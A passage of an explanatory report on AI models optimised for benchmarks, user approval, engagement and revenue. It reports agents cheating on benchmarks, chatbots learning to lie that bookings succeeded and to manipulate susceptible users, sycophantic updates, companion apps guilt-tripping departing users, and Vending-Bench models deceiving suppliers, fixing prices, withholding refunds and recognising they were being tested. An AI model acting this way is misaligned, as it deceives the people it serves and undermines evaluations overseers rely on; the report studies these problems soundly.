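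Audits can change a ranking considerably. When the software company Superconductor blocked access to known solutions in its own benchmark, the top-ranked agent fell to eighth place. However, repairs to a benchmark are easy to get wrong. Luo and colleagues describe a task in which an early version of their repair blocked the route one agent had used to reach protected material. Replaying the agent's steps confirmed that the route was closed, but in one in seven new attempts, an agent found another copy of the material. The researchers therefore recommend testing each repair with new attempts as well as the recorded exploit, and checking that an honest agent can still pass.

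After one round of repairs, BenchJack's original exploits almost always failed, but when it searched again, it found new ones that worked on most tasks in several benchmarks. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10 per cent in four of the better-designed benchmarks, and to zero in two. Where the agent and the grader ran in the same process, no patch was enough, and the benchmark needed a new design.

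Auditing also depends on fallible judges. In the study by Luo and colleagues, two of the researchers independently classified 39 attempts as legitimate, unearned or deliberate violations, and agreed on 31. The AI judges matched them on all 31, which suggests they are reliable on clear cases but provides little evidence about the eight on which the researchers disagreed. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend publishing the share of tasks that a model passes without cheating alongside its ordinary pass rate. With no instruction against cheating, GPT-5.4 passed 10 of 23 tasks overall and 2 without cheating.

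## User approval and engagement as goals

Benchmarks measure how well a model does on fixed tasks, but not whether anyone wants to use it. To measure that, developers count thumbs-up ratings, messages and returning users. These numbers are easy to collect in large amounts, and they come from the people who use the product. But using them as goals rewards a model for pleasing those people, which is not always the same as helping them.

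### Three signals from users

Momentary approval is a person's judgement of an answer they have just read. Engagement is behaviour, such as how long people talk and whether they come back. Later satisfaction is their judgement once they have seen how things turned out. Someone who asks whether to quit a job might give an encouraging answer a thumbs-up, return the next day to plan the resignation, and regret quitting six months later. The developer could learn that the advice was bad only from the regret, and by then has probably stopped collecting data on that conversation.

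| Signal | Typical measure | Delay | What can raise it without helping the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary approval | Thumbs-up, choice between two answers | Seconds | Flattery, agreement, confident errors |
| Engagement within a conversation | Number of messages | Minutes to hours | Cliffhangers, needless follow-up questions |
| Engagement over time | Daily returns, 30-day retention | Days to weeks | Flattery, emotional dependence |
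| Later satisfaction | Surveys or outcomes | Weeks to months | Poor memory, reluctance to admit a mistake |

A developer can use these signals as a training reward or to choose between versions in an A/B test. A product team can also raise engagement without retraining the model, for instance by having the chatbot end its answers with a question or remember earlier conversations. Memory saves users from repeating themselves, but it also gives the model more information about what each user likes to hear. OpenAI reports that memory has made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

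### Whether people reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when the user replied to its answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In another, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and this reduced Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27 per cent.

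To see whether human feedback encouraged this, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and a statistical model predicted people's choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, but its effect was modest. No single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

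The researchers then wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the error above the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers did not hold the mistaken beliefs, so they may have been better judges than users who do.

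Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Biased feedback and repeating a user's mistakes both increased during reinforcement learning, but best-of-n sampling with the same reward model made repeating mistakes less common. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three sets of human preferences, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The paper concludes that preference data contains local pressure to agree, which varies with subject and collection method, rather than uniformly teaching flattery. Whether this pressure matters in practice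 therefore depends on how a developer combines preference data with other signals.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It had reason to expect this to help, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data.

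Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.8. The table shows each answer's combined score as the weight on user ratings rises.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
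|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

If two changes each shift 0.2 of the weight towards user ratings, a team that tests them separately will see the honest answer score higher both times, even though the flattering answer scores higher when the changes are combined.

OpenAI's fixed tests of the new model generally looked good, and users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

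The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

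A later New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes the metrics behind the decision, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had narrowed many candidates down to the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in A/B tests preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Engagement therefore helped to select the model, even though OpenAI's own account mentions only "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure.

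The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both relied on the immediate reactions of ChatGPT users. If those users rewarded flattery in training, similar users would probably reward it in the test. Public criticism provided different evidence because people could compare examples and see a pattern that was hard to notice in a single pleasant conversation. In one example, a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the model replied that the idea had potential.

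Withdrawing HH did not fully solve the problem, because the restored version, from late March, was also too flattering. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the last couple of updates had been sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept the March version to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

### Training a chatbot for longer conversations

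Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, has openly described optimising for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a reward model trained on the app's conversations. In the simplest version, the last reply before a user left counted as a failure and every earlier reply as a success, so the company needed no human labellers. For each message, the chatbot wrote four replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest (best-of-n sampling with n = 4).

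The reward model trained on 12 million examples made conversations about 51 per cent longer than the same chatbot's without it. Increasing n lengthened conversations further but also cost more and slowed replies. A one-second delay shortened conversations by about 3 per cent.

A 30-day experiment on new users compared three reward models. The first predicted whether the user would continue the conversation. The second predicted whether the user would accept the reply without asking for another, and the third predicted both.

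| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Avoiding replies that people rejected hardly lengthened conversations, but it raised retention about twice as much as optimising for continuation did. Conversation length, which the researchers had proposed as a proxy for engagement, was therefore a poor guide to retention. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points either way, so the difference between the two models is uncertain.

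Star ratings were even less useful. About 84 per cent of ratings were the maximum of four stars, and a reward model trained to predict a four-star rating produced no clear change in conversation length. Predicting whether a reply would get at least three stars worked better, which suggests that most of the useful information was in the low ratings. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether users were better off after talking for longer or returning more often.

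### Models that manipulate only susceptible users

Feedback from a small group of users can teach a model to treat that group differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users mostly played by the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each round, the users talked to a chatbot and rated it thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings.

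In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about the trip. In another scenario, users asked for support with harmful urges, such as drug use or violence, and rewarded encouragement. The chatbot had already had safety training and at first showed almost no problematic behaviour in these conversations, but within a few rounds it was encouraging the urges.

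The researchers then made the second scenario more realistic by having most users reward good advice. Only 2 per cent approved of harmful encouragement, and the chatbot received background information describing them as gullible or dependent. It learned to encourage harm in this group while advising everyone else appropriately. The result held even when the background information did not describe these users as gullible, provided something else distinguished them. A chatbot with memory could find similar cues in a person's earlier conversations.

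Such behaviour is hard to find by sampling. If 2 per cent of users receive harmful advice, a reviewer who reads conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36 per cent chance of seeing none of them. In a product with 800 million weekly users, the same 2 per cent would be 16 million people. The trained models also often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

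Two possible remedies gave disappointing results. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect on the harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, though it improved scores on the safety tests. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, the chatbot stopped lying about success but learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

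The main weakness of the study is that the researchers decided how the users would respond. The study shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit susceptible users if their feedback rewards harm, but not how many real users give such feedback. Paid raters offer some protection because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general.

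### How flattering advice affects people

The most direct evidence from real people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first compared 11 models with human advisers. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful actions in another test set, which included lying about having sent documents. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, according to their 2025 preprint, so the rates may not apply to current models.

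They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how a supportive reply changed their average ratings, compared with a critical one.

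| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral style | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to an AI or a person | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

Participants rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the supportive chatbot more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Neither a neutral style nor telling participants that the reply came from an AI reduced the effect on their judgement. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, half of those who had received support apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had received criticism.

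In these conversations, people approved more of the chatbot that made them less willing to apologise, and were more inclined to use it again. So a developer might not solve the problem by replacing thumbs-up ratings with retention.

The size of the effect depends on the comparison. According to the preprint, the researchers instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so the experiment measured the difference between approval and disapproval. It had no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as support. In the live chat, nobody had established who was at fault, and some participants may have become too ready to blame themselves. The experiments also measured people's intentions just after one conversation, not their later behaviour.

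### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Apps that offer an AI friend or partner depend heavily on regular use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps responded when a user tried to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user 200 times per app. Each time, it exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers then classified the replies.

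Replies counted as manipulative if, for example, they made the user feel guilty, hinted at something interesting still to come, or ignored the goodbye. PolyBuzz gave such replies 59 per cent of the time, Talkie 57 per cent, Replika 31 per cent, Character.ai 26.5 per cent and Chai 13.5 per cent. The average for these five apps was 37.4 per cent. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, gave none.

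In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and sent a goodbye message. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The researchers varied only the companion's first reply to the goodbye.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average further time | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
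| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Complaining that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Protesting that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Saying that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

De Freitas and colleagues summarise this as up to a 14-fold increase in engagement. That figure refers to messages, which started from a very low base. Time increased about sixfold, but by less than a minute and a half. Still, every manipulative reply kept people longer than a polite one.

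The extra time would count as success on an engagement metric, but it did not reflect enjoyment. Curiosity explained much of the response to the hint, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the other replies. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and many seemed to stay only to be polite.

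A final experiment found that manipulative replies also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app or criticise it to others. Optimising for retention may therefore discourage crude manipulation that optimising for conversation length encourages. Cheng and colleagues found that people like flattery and want more of it, so it is harder to discourage in this way.

### A comparison with social media

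Social media companies faced a similar choice of signals long before chatbots became popular. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm with the latest posts from the accounts each user followed. The algorithm showed more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users said such posts made them feel worse about those opponents.

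Users also did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose, according to the study's 2023 preprint. The researchers then tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced angry and partisan content, but it may have favoured posts that agreed with the user's existing views.

The same drawback could affect chatbots, since someone who wants agreement may ask for it as well as click on it. A chatbot can also go further than a ranking algorithm, because it can write a new answer to suit the user rather than only choosing among posts that other people have written.

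### When engagement reflects real value

People often return to a product because it helps them. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement", and a spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company treats return visits as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. A person who uses a chatbot every day to learn a language or debug code raises the same metrics as one who depends on it for reassurance. Ignoring those metrics would also make it harder to notice when an update has made the product worse.

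Some evidence supports this defence. Irvine and colleagues raised retention most by reducing the replies that users rejected, which is a reasonable sign of better quality. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), a study of a chatbot built for conversation with the public, found that users' ratings rose with the number of turns up to a point and then dropped. They may have dropped because the chatbot ran out of new things to say. De Freitas and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI companions reduced loneliness.

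Users may also disagree with researchers about what is good for them. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February. Fortune (2026) reports that some users protested, partly because they found the newer GPT-5.2 cold. OpenAI said that 0.1 per cent of its users used GPT-4o each day, which Fortune estimated to be about 100,000 people. Their attachment could reflect comfort they had good reason to value or dependence the model had encouraged, and usage data cannot distinguish between the two.

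Engagement is probably most reliable as a measure of answer quality when users can quickly tell whether an answer worked, as with code or a recipe. It is less reliable for advice about relationships, health or beliefs, where results take longer to appear and a pleasant answer can seem better than it is.

### Evidence on wellbeing

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab carried out the largest early studies of how ChatGPT affects its users' emotional wellbeing. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, researchers analysed surveys of more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The team started the work out of concern about a new, more human-like voice, but voice made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

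The MIT Media Lab stresses that this link with heavy use is a correlation. Long conversations might make people lonelier, lonely people might talk to chatbots for longer, or both. The researchers also found worse effects among people who became attached easily in relationships and those who saw the AI as a friend. An experiment that randomly limited some people's use would be better evidence about cause. Even so, the heaviest users contribute most to engagement metrics and were doing worst, which is a reason not to treat more use as a benefit in itself.

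Severe cases make up a small share of users but still involve many people. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be about 560,000 people. Another 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures do not show how many would have had the same problems without a chatbot.

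The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Such case reports can show how a crisis develops, but not how often chatbots cause one. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Optimising for conversation length could therefore put more people in situations where those safeguards are weakest.

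### What companies intended

Chai Research clearly intended to increase engagement, because it published its method and results. OpenAI's interest in engagement is also well established. The company began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, and four employees described an October 2025 memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. The message that linked to the memo said the newer, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users.

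OpenAI's published rules discouraged sycophancy, and it withdrew the April update within days. The evidence does not show that it wanted a sycophantic model. A better-supported criticism is that the company knew of the risk and trusted its metrics anyway. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times that some harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Testing for sycophancy was feasible well before the update, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022.

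Whether companies intend their companion apps to manipulate users is mostly inferred from their incentives. De Freitas and colleagues point out that the apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, and that the one designed for wellbeing did not manipulate users. But they did not see how the companies trained or instructed their models. A clingy reply could come from a deliberate instruction, from engagement training, or from fiction in the training data in which lovers beg each other to stay. On some apps, it could also come from a character written by another user. Chai had published its engagement training two years earlier, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that gave any. Engagement training alone therefore does not explain the differences between apps.

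### Current measurements

Newer models can be less sycophantic than GPT-4o was. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back more against delusional ideas. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

The problem persists. Gray Swan now uses private questions to test models for sycophancy and for dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into doing things they did not intend. In November 2026 it reported rates of 17.0 per cent for sycophancy and 30.7 per cent for dark patterns in Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. These rates apply to Gray Swan's own scenarios, so they are not comparable with the 51 per cent that Cheng and colleagues found on Reddit posts, and they cannot show whether sycophancy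 has fallen since 2025.

### Remedies

After withdrawing the April update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to the target than a thumbs-up, but it is slow to measure. Irvine and colleagues needed 30 days and groups of at least 10,000 new users to compare retention, which is easier to record than satisfaction. A developer would therefore probably train a model to predict later satisfaction from early behaviour, which would add another proxy with its own errors.

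A launch test is easier to introduce. In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers' impressions. Such a rule could have stopped the April update, because testers had already noticed the problem. The rule would be less effective against a model that manipulates only a few users. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious conversations from the training data, which contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

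Developers can also change how they score answers. Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversation before the Claude 2 reward model scored it, and the answers it then selected were less sycophantic. But even an ideal scorer can choose only from the answers it receives. The researchers had a model write 4,096 answers, intended to be sycophantic, to each of the hardest misconceptions. The answer chosen by the ordinary reward model was sycophantic for about 75 per cent of these misconceptions, and the answer chosen by an ideal scorer was sycophantic for about 25 per cent.

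Another approach is to give users more control. ChatGPT now offers a choice of personalities and suggests breaks during long sessions. But users can ask for constant approval as easily as for blunt criticism, so this approach helps least when their immediate preference is the problem.

Laws can set limits that do not depend on what users prefer. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The reminders discourage very long sessions, but the law still allows companies to train and select models for engagement.

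Lawsuits could affect those choices more directly by making harm expensive. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025, including one from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. US states have since brought cases too. To link such a death to engagement metrics, a court would need evidence of how the company trained and chose the model. Outsiders can rarely see that evidence, but lawyers may be able to obtain it.

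## Revenue and competition as goals

Companies value engagement largely because it brings in money. Revenue is a proxy too, because a payment shows only that someone expected a product to be worth its price. A company can use revenue to decide what to build and release, so that revenue affects the model slowly, through managers' decisions. It can also tell or train a model to earn money itself. The model then finds its own ways of earning, and its owner might not approve of all of them.

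### What each way of charging rewards

| Source of revenue | What raises it | What can raise it without helping the user |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | More people renew | Flattery, dependence, difficulty in leaving |
| Pay-per-use | Customers process more text | Long answers, needless steps |
| Advertising | More views, clicks or purchases | Longer conversations, steering users towards products |

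A subscriber pays the same fee for ten messages or a thousand, but the company pays for the computing each message uses. The company therefore profits most from people who renew but use the product little. This weakens its incentive to prolong conversations and gives it a reason to limit heavy use. *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over such limits. Anthropic had advertised its Max subscription as offering "5x or 20x more usage", and a US judge allowed key claims about that wording to proceed while dismissing others.

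Under pay-per-use pricing, a model that takes twice as many steps to finish a task can bring in twice as much money, provided the customer keeps paying. But business customers can compare bills. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40 per cent compared with Opus 5. The figure comes from a document written for investors, but it suggests that Anthropic expects to gain more from cheaper tasks than from longer ones.

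### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertising on ChatGPT's free tier and its $8-a-month Go plan. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promised that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations and that it would always offer a paid tier without ads. It also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

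The test began in the United States in February. Advertisers at first paid $60 per thousand views, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US*. At 6 cents a view, a free user who saw 133 ads in a month brought in as much as the Go fee. In May, OpenAI let advertisers pay per click and gave them tools to track purchases, according to its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026).

Charging per click gives OpenAI more reason to favour conversations that lead to a purchase, even short ones. Longer conversations can still bring in more money if they include more ad views. For example, if one view in 100 leads to a click worth $3, each extra view earns 3 cents on average.

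The promise about time spent does not cover the number of ads people click or the number of daily users, which OpenAI had set a goal of raising only months earlier. OpenAI's post launching the test, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), leaves the promise out of its passage on long-term value and discusses the relevance of ads instead. But OpenAI said in the same post that the test put its January principles into practice, so the omission did not withdraw the promise.

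There is little public evidence on whether OpenAI keeps these promises. In March it reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures. Outsiders could test whether ads influence answers by asking the same questions from accounts with and without ads. To check the promise about time spent, they would need OpenAI's internal records of how it chooses between versions of ChatGPT.

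Advertising has grown quickly since then. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. With more than a billion weekly users, that is at most about a dollar per user per year, so advertising is probably still a weak pressure on the product. By then, most campaigns paid for clicks or aimed at outcomes such as sales, and OpenAI planned to explore "more native" ways for businesses to reach users. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) describes picture ads, introduced in October, that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the ads now run in 89 countries. None of these changes breaks the January promises, but OpenAI has more to lose if ad revenue falls.

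### Anthropic's decision against advertising

Five days before the ChatGPT test began, Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think* to keep Claude free of ads. It argued that if a user mentioned sleeping badly, an assistant with ads would have a reason to look for something to sell as well as for causes such as stress. Even ads kept separate from the answers, it said, would encourage a company to maximise time spent and return visits, although the most useful conversation might be short. Anthropic also predicted that advertising incentives would expand once they became part of revenue targets, and promised to explain its reasons if it changed its policy.

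Anthropic has so far kept its promise. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing shows no advertising business. Its revenue from metered use and subscriptions was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. It has also committed to spending at least $269 billion on computing power. Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that the listing and these spending commitments could test its rejection of advertising.

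AI companies without ads still have an incentive to encourage use, because subscriptions depend on people coming back and metered revenue grows with the amount of text. Anthropic's statement that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" is therefore too strong.

### Training models to win customers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) is the most direct test of what happens when a model is trained to win customers. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete at writing sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

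For each item, a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, each chose one. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the majority's choice (best-of-n sampling with n = 2). A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each simulated person thought of the two messages.

The researchers had each trained model compete against its original version on 1,024 new items. GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation or disinformation. The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55 per cent of comparisons.

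| Contest | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentioned the material. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

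The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where the number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. Llama's increase in sales misrepresentation was only about three pitches, which is less than the results varied when GPT-4o checked the same original pitches three times. Llama's social media posts won more often and became more accurate, so competing for an audience does not always increase deception.

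The paper's abstract oversimplifies the trade-off by pairing a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. In the run that produced the sales gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7 per cent.

The simulated audience was a good guide to real preferences in the one case the researchers tested. When people compared sales pitches from the trained and original Llama models, they chose the trained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), which is very close to the simulated result. But the participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. They didn't spend money or find out whether the claims were true.

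The effect on honesty depended more heavily on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The trained models won about as often or more often. Sales misrepresentation still rose by 18 per cent on average, but disinformation in the election contest did not rise. El and Zou also acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications. A buyer who discovers that the watch case is not silicone can return it and leave a bad review, which the simulated buyers could not do.

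### Models told to run a business

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, measures how well a model earns money by having it run a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices, and its score is its final bank balance. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries may fail and customers may demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The model's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance. In a separate version, the Arena, several models compete at the same location.

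The benchmark shows what models will do when given a financial goal. Unlike El and Zou's experiment, it does not train them. The table lists average balances from the solo version and conduct from both versions.

| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival quotes, broke 11 price truces |
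| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments from suppliers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories, misled suppliers about agreed terms |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Withheld a promised refund, fixed prices with a rival |

The figures for GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). All three models deceived suppliers, but none colluded with competitors. GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance in that comparison, at $15,515.

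Opus 4.6 was the top earner when Andon Labs tested it at running a vending machine business. It agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar, then decided that "every dollar matters" and kept the money, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could break US competition law but still moved towards a similar arrangement.

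Better conduct has sometimes come with lower earnings. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that largely stopped its predecessors' deception but earned less than they did. It still joined some price cartels. The next model, described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, returned to deceptive negotiation, telling a supplier that a competing distributor had offered a lower price when none had.

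But misconduct is a poor predictor of earnings. Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers and still made less than Opus 5, while GPT-6 Sol made more than Opus 5 without colluding. Skill in ordering and pricing may matter more than dishonesty. Each average also comes from only five or six runs, with a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5. Andon Labs could test the effect of the goal more directly by running the same models with an explicit ban on deception and comparing their conduct and balances.

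The newest result is harder to interpret because the model recognised the benchmark. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November 2026. The model recalled details from the paper about the benchmark, and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customers' complaints were test questions. It also placed orders too small to earn wholesale discounts and bargained weakly. A model that thinks it is being tested may behave differently in a real shop, so neither its low earnings nor its conduct reliably predicts what it would do there.

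### Why one company may be unable to hold back

El and Zou warn that market competition could become a "race to the bottom" because customers choose based on what they can see, such as a persuasive pitch or a pleasant answer. A company that optimises for these qualities gains customers, while other people bear much of the harm. A rival that holds back loses some of the revenue it needs to train its next model. It must then copy the practice or shrink, and either way the practice covers more of the market.

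Suppose two companies share a market worth 100, and a company that optimises gets 56 per cent of sales if its rival does not. People preferred the trained model's pitches at roughly this rate. The table shows what the first company earns.

| First company | Rival holds back | Rival optimises |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 50 | 44 |
| Optimises | 56 | 50 |

The first company earns 6 more by optimising, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both optimise. Each earns 50, the same as if neither had optimised, but customers receive more misleading pitches.

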